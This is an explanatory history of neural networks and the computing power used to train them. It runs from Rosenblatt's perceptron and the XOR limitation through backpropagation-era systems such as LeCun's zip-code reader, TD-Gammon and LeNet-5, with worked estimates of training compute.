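# Neural network capability and computing power, from the 1950s to today

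## How is a neural network's use of computing power measured?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable values that no programmer writes by hand. The input might be the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the output scores for "cat" and "dog". Researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s, on computers millions of times slower than today's. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems from machine learning, the wider field that includes neural networks. In their trend, the arithmetic used to produce a system grows from about 3 × 10⁴ operations in 1952 (10⁴ is a 1 followed by four zeros) to about 8 × 10²³ for the largest systems of 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that Grok-3, which the company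 xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass 10²⁶ operations.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight (or parameter), adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the results of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, so a layer that takes 100 numbers and gives out 10 has 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights. Without the fixed function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

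Training is the search for good weights. It usually starts with random weights and a collection of examples with their right answers. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with the right answer, and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats this for each example, and may go through the whole collection dozens or hundreds of times.

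Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, even when several layers lie between that weight and the output. It starts from the error at the output and moves back through the network one layer at a time, reusing values from the forward pass. For this reason, *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines the forward pass as both calculating and storing the intermediate values.

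A network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no fixed function is enough to show the procedure. The first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so an input of 2 gives a hidden value of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and an output of 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the gap (output minus right answer), the error's slope with respect to the output (how fast the error rises as the output rises) is the gap itself, 3 − 5 = −2.

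The second weight multiplied a hidden value of 1, so its slope is −2 × 1 = −2. To find the first weight's slope, the computer passes the −2 back through the second weight, which gives −2 × 3 = −6, and multiplies that by the input, which gives −6 × 2 = −12. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the error. The computer then multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a rate of 0.01, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.62 and the second from 3 to 3.02. The same input now gives about 3.74, and the gap has shrunk from 2 to about 1.26.

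### FLOP, FLOP/s and MIPS

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding, so its natural unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two real numbers. ("Floating-point" refers to the way computers store such numbers, as digits and an exponent.) FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. They are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPs" for the total and others use "FLOPS" for the speed.

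Older sources rate computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The usual reference was the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer whose speed counted as 1 MIPS. An instruction can multiply two numbers, fetch a number from memory, compare two values or jump to another part of the program. When Jack Gibson of IBM drew up a typical mix of instructions for scientific programs in 1959, floating-point arithmetic made up only about 12% of it and loading and storing 31%. By the mid-1980s engineers were mocking MIPS as a "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed", because the mix differs from program to program and the work that one instruction does differs from machine to machine.

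There is therefore no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOP/s, and a conversion can give the order of magnitude at best. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in a study of brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relied on MIPS for their long-run trends but warned that it is not a reliable indicator. In their fit, as reported in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), FLOP/s grow as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a computer with a million times the MIPS of an older one would have only about 220,000 times the FLOP/s. The choice of unit also affects price trends. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, the MIPS that a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years and the FLOP/s every 7.7 years. Over fifty years at those rates, MIPS per dollar would grow more than 250 times as much as FLOP/s per dollar.

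A computer's performance depends on its memory and how fast it moves data, as well as its speed in FLOP/s. In a report on the computing power of the brain, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy points out that arithmetic units sit idle if memory is too small or data arrives too slowly. In one of its examples, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connection strengths in a brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

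### What a training run costs

For a fully connected network, a short rule gives the training compute, the total number of operations in the run that produced it:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × examples × passes through the examples

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer calculates each weight's slope and passes the error on to the layer below. Each of these two steps takes roughly another 2 FLOP per weight.

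Training a network with 1,000 weights on 1,000 examples, each used 100 times, takes 6 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 6 × 10⁸ FLOP. A computer that sustains one million FLOP/s finishes the training in 600 seconds, or ten minutes.

The 6 is a rule of thumb. Hobbhahn and Sevilla found, in work for Epoch AI, that the backward pass takes between one and three times as much computing as the forward pass, so the true figure lies between 4 and 8. The low end applies where most of the weights are in the first layer, because the computer does not have to pass the error back to the input (in the two-weight example, the calculation stopped at −12). The high end applies where the computer changes the weights after every example instead of once per large batch, since each change takes about 2 more FLOP per weight. In a network with both features, as a small early network might well have, the two effects can cancel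 and the figure is 6 again. Hobbhahn's tests on small networks agreed with this analysis, although the software that counted the operations was known to miscount some.

A bigger error arises when a network uses the same weight many times. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for many years, slides a small grid of weights across the whole picture. Take a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 weights and a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, with a border of zeros so that the grid can be centred on every pixel. The network performs 25 multiplications at each of the 784 positions, or 19,600 in all. With the additions, a forward pass takes 39,200 FLOP, whereas doubling the number of weights would give only 50. The estimate for such networks must therefore start from the number of multiplications, or equivalently the number of connections. The same factor of 3 then accounts for the forward and backward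 passes together.

Some weights also involve no arithmetic. Many language networks start from a table that holds a row of numbers for each word, and looking up a row requires no multiplication. The Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, has about 210 million weights, about 62 million of them in such tables. Multiplying 6 by the number of weights and by the 7.5 billion words and word pieces in its training run gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is lower, at 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

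When nobody has published a network's design, researchers can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database, puts this share at 30–50% for large modern runs. One of its examples is ImageGPT, an image network that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% of peak, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

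Epoch AI's estimates have wide margins of error. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented entries and a factor of about 31 for its speculative ones. For older systems, Epoch AI counts whole-number operations if the systems mainly used those. It doesn't adjust for the precision of the numbers, so an operation in a 1960 program counts the same as one on a modern chip. This seems reasonable for trends that span twenty powers of ten, but a twofold difference between two old systems is not meaningful.

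### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The computing power of the time" can mean the speed of the best machine in the world, which may be very different from the speed of the computers researchers had on their desks. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gives figures for two machines from 1997. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion that year, had special chips that calculated chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would. A personal computer of the same year offered a little over 100 MIPS.

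The computers most researchers used did not speed up at the same rate as the fastest ones. According to Moravec, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. AI groups used machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s and $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and by the 1990s many worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. These figures are rounded, MIPS is a poor unit of computing power, and Moravec himself names chess as an exception. Even so, a history of neural networks based on record-breaking supercomputers would overstate the computing power most researchers had.

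Training compute depends on how long a computer runs as well as on its speed. A machine running at one million FLOP/s performs about 2.6 × 10¹² operations in a month, and one a hundred times faster does the same number in about seven hours. A researcher with a slow computer and no deadline could therefore train a larger network than the computer's speed suggests.

Experimental compute is the total for all the trials, including failed ones, that led to a method or a network. Published figures normally leave it out, and Epoch AI's definition of training compute covers only the final version of a system. Suppose the researcher with the ten-minute network tried fifty versions before settling on one. The training compute is still 6 × 10⁸ FLOP, but the experimental compute is 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the work took more than eight hours of machine time. If one run of a larger network takes a week, fifty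 runs take most of a year, so a computer may be fast enough to train a network with a good method but too slow for anyone to discover the method on it. According to Moravec, chess programs improved in much the same way, through a handful of good ideas that programmers picked out by trial and error from a larger number.

All four of these concern making a network. Running it takes far less computation, because each answer needs only one forward pass. The invented network needs 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 FLOP per answer, or two thousandths of a second on the same machine, and its training took as much computation as 300,000 answers. The gap is wider for modern networks. Open Philanthropy cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. An old computer might therefore have been able to run a network that it could never have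 trained.

### Why capability is harder to measure

Sevilla and colleagues attribute progress in machine learning to computing power, data and better algorithms. They call computing power the easiest of the three to quantify and treat it as a proxy for that progress. The proxy is useful because capability has no unit of its own. An operation is roughly the same in any decade, but researchers move on to harder tests once networks do well on the old ones, so few tests stay in use long enough to compare a network from 1960 with one from today.

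Error rates are not useful for comparing networks across different tasks. A 5% error rate is much easier to reach when sorting handwritten digits into ten classes than when recognizing a thousand kinds of object, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. A 45% error rate would be hopeless for reading digits, but it could earn a lot of money when predicting whether a share price will rise or fall tomorrow, because guessing is wrong about half the time and the best possible forecast may not do much better.

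Chess, unlike most fields, has a single scale of ability that covers a long period, because ratings come from games between players. Moravec's chart shows chess machines rising from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Within one family of neural networks, fitted formulas called scaling laws can relate training compute to test scores fairly closely. Epoch AI finds that across networks that differ in design, data or training method, scores still rise with compute but are harder to predict from it.

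## What could neural networks do on the computers of 1958 to 1985?

Between 1958 and 1985, neural networks learned to sort simple shapes and symbols into a small number of classes. The best-known machines had between about 500 and 7,000 adjustable weights, and few researchers knew how to train more than one layer of them. Much of the early work came from Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, who called his networks perceptrons. Rosenblatt wrote in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) that he meant them primarily as models of the brain and only secondarily as pattern-recognition devices.

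### The perceptron and its learning rule

Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) described a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit receives signals from randomly chosen sensory units, adds some and subtracts others, and fires (switches on) if the result reaches a threshold. These connections never change. A response unit then adds up the signals from the association units, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and fires if the total reaches its own threshold. Engineers call the perceptron a single-layer network because only the connections to the response unit change during learning.

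In the simplest of the 1958 versions, an association unit gained strength whenever it was active, and the experimenter forced the right response during training. By 1960 Rosenblatt had a better rule, which changes weights only after a mistake. If the response unit stays off when it should fire, the rule adds a fixed step to the weight of every active connection. If the unit fires when it should stay off, the rule subtracts the same step. In symbols:

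change in weight = step × (right answer − output) × input

Suppose a response unit has two inputs, a threshold of 1, both weights at 0 and a step of 0.5, and must learn to fire when at least one input is on. The experimenter turns on the first input alone. The sum is 0, so the unit stays off, and the rule raises the first weight to 0.5. Turning on the second input alone raises the second weight to 0.5 in the same way. With both inputs on, the sum is 1 and the unit correctly fires. In the next round, each input alone still gives only 0.5, so the rule raises each weight to 1, and the unit makes no more mistakes.

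Rosenblatt also proved that if any setting of the weights solves a task, the rule will reach a solution in a finite number of steps from any starting point, provided that every example keeps recurring. Olazaran (1991), whose thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* draws on interviews with the researchers, reports that this theorem caused considerable excitement. The theorem did not establish how long training would take.

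### The IBM simulation and the Mark I

Rosenblatt's group began by simulating perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer in 1957. A typical task was to tell squares from circles when the shapes could appear anywhere in the picture. In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) used the theory to predict that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 92% of shapes from its training and 85% of new ones. With endless training, both figures would settle at 88.7%, and higher accuracy would require more association units. He reported that the simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but he gave no measured scores.

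The task was difficult because a perceptron of this kind compares the areas that shapes cover, not their outlines. Two squares in opposite corners share no area, so the perceptron finds no similarity between them. It therefore needed 100 to 200 examples of each shape, in many positions, before it could classify a new example reliably. Without an experimenter to force the right responses, the same perceptron drifted towards giving one answer to every shape.

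A digital computer processes the connections of a simulated network one after another, whereas in a physical network they all act at once. Rosenblatt noted early on that the computing load soon becomes excessive as the number of connections grows. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling both layers quadruples the work. He therefore wanted special hardware, but he thought the cost of an association unit would first have to fall to a few percent of its cost with conventional components.

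Frank Rosenblatt's group finished the Mark I perceptron in Buffalo in the late 1950s. The machine filled a room and had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit could take signals from up to 40 photocells, so there were at most about 20,000 fixed connections. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer (a variable resistor, like a volume knob) turned by its own electric motor.

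Less is recorded about what the Mark I learned than about how it was built. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, an earlier demonstration involved learning to tell whether a dot was on the left or the right, and the Mark I's task was to recognize written letters. Rosenblatt had imagined far more ambitious uses in 1958, including reading handwriting, obeying spoken commands and describing new environments from a spacecraft, though he warned that practical applications would not come soon.

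### ADALINE and its successors

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff, at Stanford University, developed a second learning rule in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt. Their unit, ADALINE (for "adaptive linear neuron"), also adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. In Rosenblatt's rule, the correction depends only on whether the final yes or no was right, so every correction is the same size. Widrow and Hoff measured the gap between the right answer and the sum before the threshold, and made the correction proportional to that gap, so corrections shrink as the gap closes. If the sum is 0.5 and should be 1, a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the weight of each active input. Backpropagation later grew out of this rule.

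An ADALINE was the size of a small suitcase. Its weights were "memistors", resistors about a centimetre long whose resistance changed as an electric current deposited metal on them or removed it. Widrow took an ADALINE to Rosenblatt's laboratory. Decades later, he told Olazaran that it had solved a small problem that the Mark I had great trouble with. He blamed the Mark I's random wiring, which broke up any structure in the picture before the adjustable weights could use it. Widrow was not a neutral witness, but neither his group nor the one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used random wiring in its machines.

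Those two groups also built larger networks, with the sizes that Olazaran records:

| Machine | Builders | Adjustable weights | Device used for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I | Rosenblatt's group | 512 | Potentiometer with a motor |
| Madaline (many ADALINEs) | Widrow's group | 1,000 | Memistor |
| Minos | SRI | 6,600 | Magnetic core with several holes |

Widrow's group found that such networks can learn the right yes-or-no answers for about twice as many random patterns as they have weights, or about 2,000 patterns for the largest Madaline. In a 1963 article, partly reprinted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), Widrow recalled that an early Madaline performed well at a technical meeting even though about a quarter of its circuits turned out to be defective because of bad workmanship.

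Minos had the best-documented test of the three. Its designers used 100 lenses and 100 photographic masks to pick out features of a picture, an idea they took from new research on vision in cats and frogs. They tried to teach it 15 military map symbols, with five slides of each. After 75 rounds of training on the 75 slides, Minos was still making about five errors per round. A fault in the projector ended the experiment.

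This took little arithmetic. Making 75 passes over 75 slides with 6,600 weights, at no more than about 4 FLOP per weight for each slide, requires roughly 1.5 × 10⁸ FLOP. A computer that sustains one million FLOP/s would finish in two and a half minutes. But the SRI group had no computer when it started. Charles Rosen, who led the project, told Olazaran that anyone without one had to build "right from scratch all the bits and pieces". The group got a digital computer in June 1964, four years after the main project began.

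### What one layer cannot learn

The standard example of a task beyond a single layer is "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit has two inputs and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four cases give four conditions:

- neither input on, so the unit must stay off: 0 < t
- only the first on, so it must fire: a ≥ t
- only the second on, so it must fire: b ≥ t
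- both on, so it must stay off: a + b < t

The second and third conditions together give a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is larger than t, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights can compute XOR. If the experimenter retrains the unit that had learned to fire for "at least one" on XOR, the case with both inputs on lowers the two weights from 1 to 0.5, the single-input cases raise them back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever, however fast the computer is.

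An extra layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, and another fires if both are. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1. A perceptron's association units can do the same job if some of them happen to have suitable connections to both inputs. What a perceptron can learn therefore depends on how much of the picture its association units cover.

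Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out this dependence mathematically. They showed, for example, that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is all one piece (connectedness) if each association unit covers only a small patch of the picture. Their example is a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces, so the problem is again XOR, with the two ends as the inputs. To answer correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone. Because no unit covers both ends, the two increases add up when both changes are made. The total is then even higher, and the perceptron wrongly reports one piece.

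Minsky and Papert extended the theorem to perceptrons whose association units can each connect to points anywhere in the image, but only to a limited number of them. They also proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. The Mark I could not do this for its full image, because it had 400 photocells and at most 40 connections per unit.

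All these proofs concern networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that extending the work to networks with several would be sterile, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. The practical obstacle was training. Rosenblatt's 1962 book had a section on "back-propagating error correction" for networks with two adjustable layers. But his units were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, and there was no slope to pass back to the earlier layer.

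### How the controversy closed and reopened

Neural network research was already in trouble when *Perceptrons* appeared. Liu dates the start of the decline to about 1965, and Olazaran dates the crisis to the mid-1960s, when results from Madaline and Minos were disappointing and a rival approach, symbolic AI, was gaining support. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, which suited digital computers well. The US defence research agency (then ARPA, later DARPA) concentrated its money and machines for AI at MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, where symbolic research was strong. The SRI group switched to symbolic AI, Widrow's group turned to single units as signal filters, and Rosenblatt's group ran out of funds before he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

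The book may well have prolonged the decline, but it cannot have started it, because the decline began four years earlier. Minsky and Papert wrote in a severe tone and judged most of the writing on perceptrons to be "without scientific value". Rosenblatt had admitted in 1962 that the early reports lacked mathematical rigour, and he complained that excited newspaper coverage had damaged the work's reputation. Widrow's group later changed the "neuron" in ADALINE's name to "element" because neural networks had gone out of fashion.

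Olazaran says the controversy closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s, when methods for training several layers had won over many researchers. He argues that a theory counts as technically superior because its side has won, so its superiority cannot explain the victory. That goes too far for the theorems, which are true regardless of which side has better funding. His argument is more convincing about what people inferred from them, because people treated a proof about single-layer networks as a reason to give up on networks with several layers, although nobody had proved a similar result for those.

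### One million instructions per second, for thirty years

Moravec puts the computing power available to a typical AI program at a constant 1 MIPS for nearly all of this period. In the caption to a chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, he adds that as computers became cheaper, AI researchers bought many more of them instead of faster ones. Record-breaking machines get the full benefit of better technology because their buyers keep spending millions. Chess programs ran on faster computers than other AI programs because computer companies, attracted by the game's prestige, lent their most powerful machines. After 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling, and its power doubled every year to reach 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

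Moravec's caption includes no data on which machines he counted, but some other facts fit his claim. The VAX-11/780, the computer that defined 1 MIPS, dates from 1977, in the middle of his period. Neural networks also grew little. According to Liu, researchers around 1985 could train four-layer networks with about 10⁴ weights, not many more than Minos had in the early 1960s, although Minos was special hardware and the later networks ran as software.

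Price trends allow a rougher check. If the price of a research computer fell 2,000-fold in thirty years, from $6 million to $3,000, how much speed it gained depends on the measure. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for MIPS per dollar, a given speed would have become about 230,000 times cheaper over the same period, so the $3,000 machine would have been more than a hundred times as fast as the $6 million one. On their trend for FLOP/s per dollar, it would have been only about four times as fast. Moravec's constant may therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in MIPS but nearly right in FLOP/s. His wider point still holds, because even a hundredfold gain is small compared with the 230,000-fold gain that a constant budget would have bought.

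### Two researchers who gave up

In 1951, before he became the field's best-known critic, Marvin Minsky built a neural network machine with about 40 neurons and nearly 300 vacuum tubes, at least one of which was usually broken. In Jeremy Bernstein's December 1981 profile in *The New Yorker*, which Liu quotes, Minsky said he had once hoped that a big enough random network might, by luck, learn to picture things. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", and he could not afford such a machine. At seven tubes per neuron, a million neurons would have needed seven million tubes. But Minsky did not rule out either explanation, so his account is only partial evidence that hardware was the problem.

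Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, told a similar story in a 2021 interview, *Singularity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which Liu also quotes. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton give a talk, in 1981 as he remembers it. He and his fellow students then wrote their own network program from scratch. It learned XOR and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and then for another day without converging (settling on a solution), so they went back to rule-based systems. Norvig said it would probably have converged in five seconds with today's computing power.

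Norvig's account is more direct than Minsky's, but he was speaking forty years later about a network that he never saw succeed. A night and a day at one million FLOP/s come to about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations. For a network with 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, that would have been enough for more than 20,000 passes through the data. Norvig did not give the size of his network or the speed of his machine, so the network may have been much too large for the computer. But a programming mistake or a badly chosen learning rate would have looked the same as a lack of computing power, and with each attempt taking a day or more, the students had little chance to find the cause.

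## What did multi-layer networks achieve on the machines of 1986 to 2000?

Between 1986 and 2000, multi-layer networks learned to read handwritten digits as accurately as the best rival methods and to play backgammon nearly as well as the strongest human players. Researchers trained them mostly on workstations (the desktop computers engineers used) for anywhere from a few days to more than a month. They used backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. Because backpropagation needs the slope of each unit's output, researchers replaced Rosenblatt's on-or-off units with units whose output changes smoothly.

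Smooth units required more computation. If every unit sends out 0 or 1, a computer can find a weighted sum just by adding up the weights of the active inputs. A unit that sends out 0.37 requires a multiplication for every weight. Yann LeCun, who joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988 and led much of its work on reading digits, argues in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that such units became practical only when workstations approached one million multiplications and additions per second, in the late 1980s. Another obstacle, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), was critics' warning that training would get stuck at poor settings that no small change improves (local minima). Researchers learned only by trying that this rarely caused serious trouble.

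| System | Task | Weights | Machine | Training time | Training compute (estimate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code reader, 1989 | Reading single digits | 9,760 | SUN-4/260 workstation | 3 days | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 5.0% errors |
| TD-Gammon, early 1990s | Backgammon | Over 25,000 | IBM RS/6000 workstation | Over a month | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP | Won 13 of 31 games against a former world champion |
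| LeNet-5, 1998 | Reading single digits | 60,000 | One 200 MHz processor in a Silicon Graphics server | 2–3 days | 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 0.95% errors, on an easier set of digits |

### The zip-code reader

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network with about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights to recognize handwritten digits. The digits came from zip codes on envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors of the US Postal Service found the zip code on each envelope and cut it into single digits. After 23 passes through 7,291 training images, the network misread 10 of them and 102 of 2,007 new ones (5.0%).

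The training compute follows from the number of multiplications, about 64,000 per image:

- forward pass: 64,000 × 2 = 128,000 FLOP
- forward and backward passes together: 3 × 128,000 = 384,000 FLOP
- images shown: 7,291 × 23 = 167,693
- whole run: 384,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Three days contain 259,200 seconds, so the workstation sustained an estimated 250,000 FLOP/s. The number of multiplications comes from a 2022 reconstruction of the network, whose author had to guess some of the connections. The total also leaves out weight updates, which would add about 5%, and a refinement that adjusted the size of each step. The shortcut of 6 FLOP per weight per image would give only 9.8 × 10⁹ FLOP, but it underestimates the computation in convolutional networks like this one.

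The same group soon built a larger version, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). They added printed digits to the data and trained a network with 98,442 connections for 30 passes over 9,840 images. This also took about three days, on a newer SPARCstation 1. The same arithmetic gives about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 670,000 FLOP/s, which is nearly three times as much computing as before in the same time. The error rate on all the test digits was 3.4%, but every error was on a handwritten digit, so the rate for those alone was about 4.6%, only a little better than before.

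A post office can pass unclear digits to a person. The larger network reached a 1% error rate on handwritten digits when it rejected the 9% it classified with the least confidence. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits. About half of the network's errors came from digits that were badly separated from their neighbors, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data. More computing power for the network would have done little to reduce either kind of error.

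### How convolution cuts the number of weights

All these digit readers were convolutional networks. The first layer of the larger zip-code network slides four small grids across the image, each with 25 weights and one adjustable constant. Each grid visits 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and the network has a separate unit for each position, or 2,304 units in all. The image, with its border, is 28 × 28 pixels. The number of weights in this layer depends on how the designers connect it:

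| Connections of each unit | Multiplications and constants per image | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| To every pixel | 1,808,640 | 1,808,640 |
| To its own patch of 5 × 5 pixels | 59,904 | 59,904 |
| To its own patch, with the same 26 values for all 576 units of a grid | 59,904 | 104 |

Connecting each unit to a small patch cuts the arithmetic thirtyfold. Sharing the weights leaves only 104 numbers to learn, though it doesn't reduce the arithmetic further. To train the shared weights, the computer finds a slope for every connection as usual, then adds up the slopes of all the connections that share a weight.

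Le Cun and colleagues wanted to limit the number of free weights mainly because they had few images. A network with far more weights than it needs can fit the training images and still do badly on new ones. Sharing weights also suits the task, since a grid that detects the end of a stroke in one corner will detect it anywhere else. The network's 98,442 connections shared 2,578 free weights. The group reached that number partly by pruning an earlier design with four times as many free weights.

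In 1998, LeCun and colleagues compared this design with many other methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. An ordinary network with 300 hidden units and about 238,000 weights misclassified 4.7% of the test digits. LeNet-1, a convolutional network of the 1989 type with about 2,600 weights, misclassified 1.7% and needed less than half as many multiplications per digit.

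### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM chose backgammon because computers could not play it well by looking far ahead. The dice can fall in 21 ways, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so there are about 400 possibilities per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to be good at judging positions. TD-Gammon's network took a position as input and gave an estimate of the outcome, such as the probability that White would win. To choose a move, the program scored the position each legal move would lead to and played the move with the best score.

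No expert told the network the right scores. It played both sides of every game and learned from the difference between one estimate and the next, a method called temporal difference learning:

change in weights = learning rate × (next estimate − present estimate) × a sum of the slopes of all estimates so far

Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, then 50% one move later. The first estimate now looks too high, so the computer adjusts the weights to lower it. It also corrects earlier estimates, but less strongly. Tesauro multiplied the correction by 0.7 for each move further back, so the estimate just before the 60% one gets 0.7 of the correction and the one before that gets 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 for a White win, 0 for a loss) replaces the next estimate.

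The first backgammon networks in Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* received only the number of pieces on each point of the board. The best had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games over two weeks. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program that good intermediate players beat about 60% of the time and experts about 75%. A network of the same type that learned from more than 15,000 positions judged by experts won only 59.4%. Each test ran to 10,000 games, so the difference is not due to chance.

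Tesauro then added inputs, such as the strength of a blockade, that he had designed by hand for an earlier program, Neurogammon. The best of the new networks had 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights. Training it on more than 300,000 games took over a month of processor time on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. The trained network won 73% of its games against Gammontool.

By these figures, training took roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 7 million FLOP/s for a month. Scoring one position takes about 2 × 25,000 = 50,000 FLOP, so scoring 20 of them to choose a move takes about 10⁶ FLOP. Learning from the move adds perhaps 150,000, and training covered 300,000 games of about 55 moves each. The total is about 300 times what the zip-code reader had needed, because Tesauro's run lasted ten times as long on a computer that sustained about thirty times the speed.

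Tesauro could use such a long run because his program made its own data, whereas a person had to label every digit. But computing time was still a limit. Tesauro found that the number of games needed and the time per game each grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the total time grew roughly with the square of that number. A network with twice as many weights would have taken more than four months, and one with ten times as many over eight years.

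*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 1.0 of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against top backgammon players in late 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, with more training and a search two moves deep, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Each game is worth at least one point, so luck alone typically shifts a 40-game total by six points or more, and this session cannot prove that the program had caught up.

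The reaction of expert players is better evidence. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played the same bold move on an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared.

### LeNet-5 and the cheque reader

LeNet-5 scaled up the design of the zip-code readers to a 32 × 32 input image, 345,308 connections and 60,000 free weights. LeCun and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over the 60,000 MNIST training digits. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when they added 540,000 randomly distorted copies to the training data. The fall from 5.0% in 1989 overstates the progress, because MNIST is easier than the zip-code data (LeNet-1 misread only 1.7% of its test digits).

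The 20 passes took about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP, counting each connection as one multiplication. Over two to three days, that is 10 to 14 million FLOP/s, which agrees with LeCun's recollection that typical research workstations of the 1990s ran at about 10 million. In 1998 he and his colleagues wrote that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken several weeks to train in 1989 and needed more data than they had, so they never considered it. At the SPARCstation's 670,000 FLOP/s, the run would have lasted about six weeks, which supports their claim about training time.

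LeNet-5's lead in accuracy was small. A version of the support vector machine, a rival method that draws the widest possible gap between classes, also reached an error rate of 0.8%. Combining three slightly smaller networks gave 0.7%, but that is hardly a difference because the error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points. LeNet-5 had a clearer advantage in computation. A standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, roughly forty times as many as LeNet-5, and the more accurate version needed about twice that.

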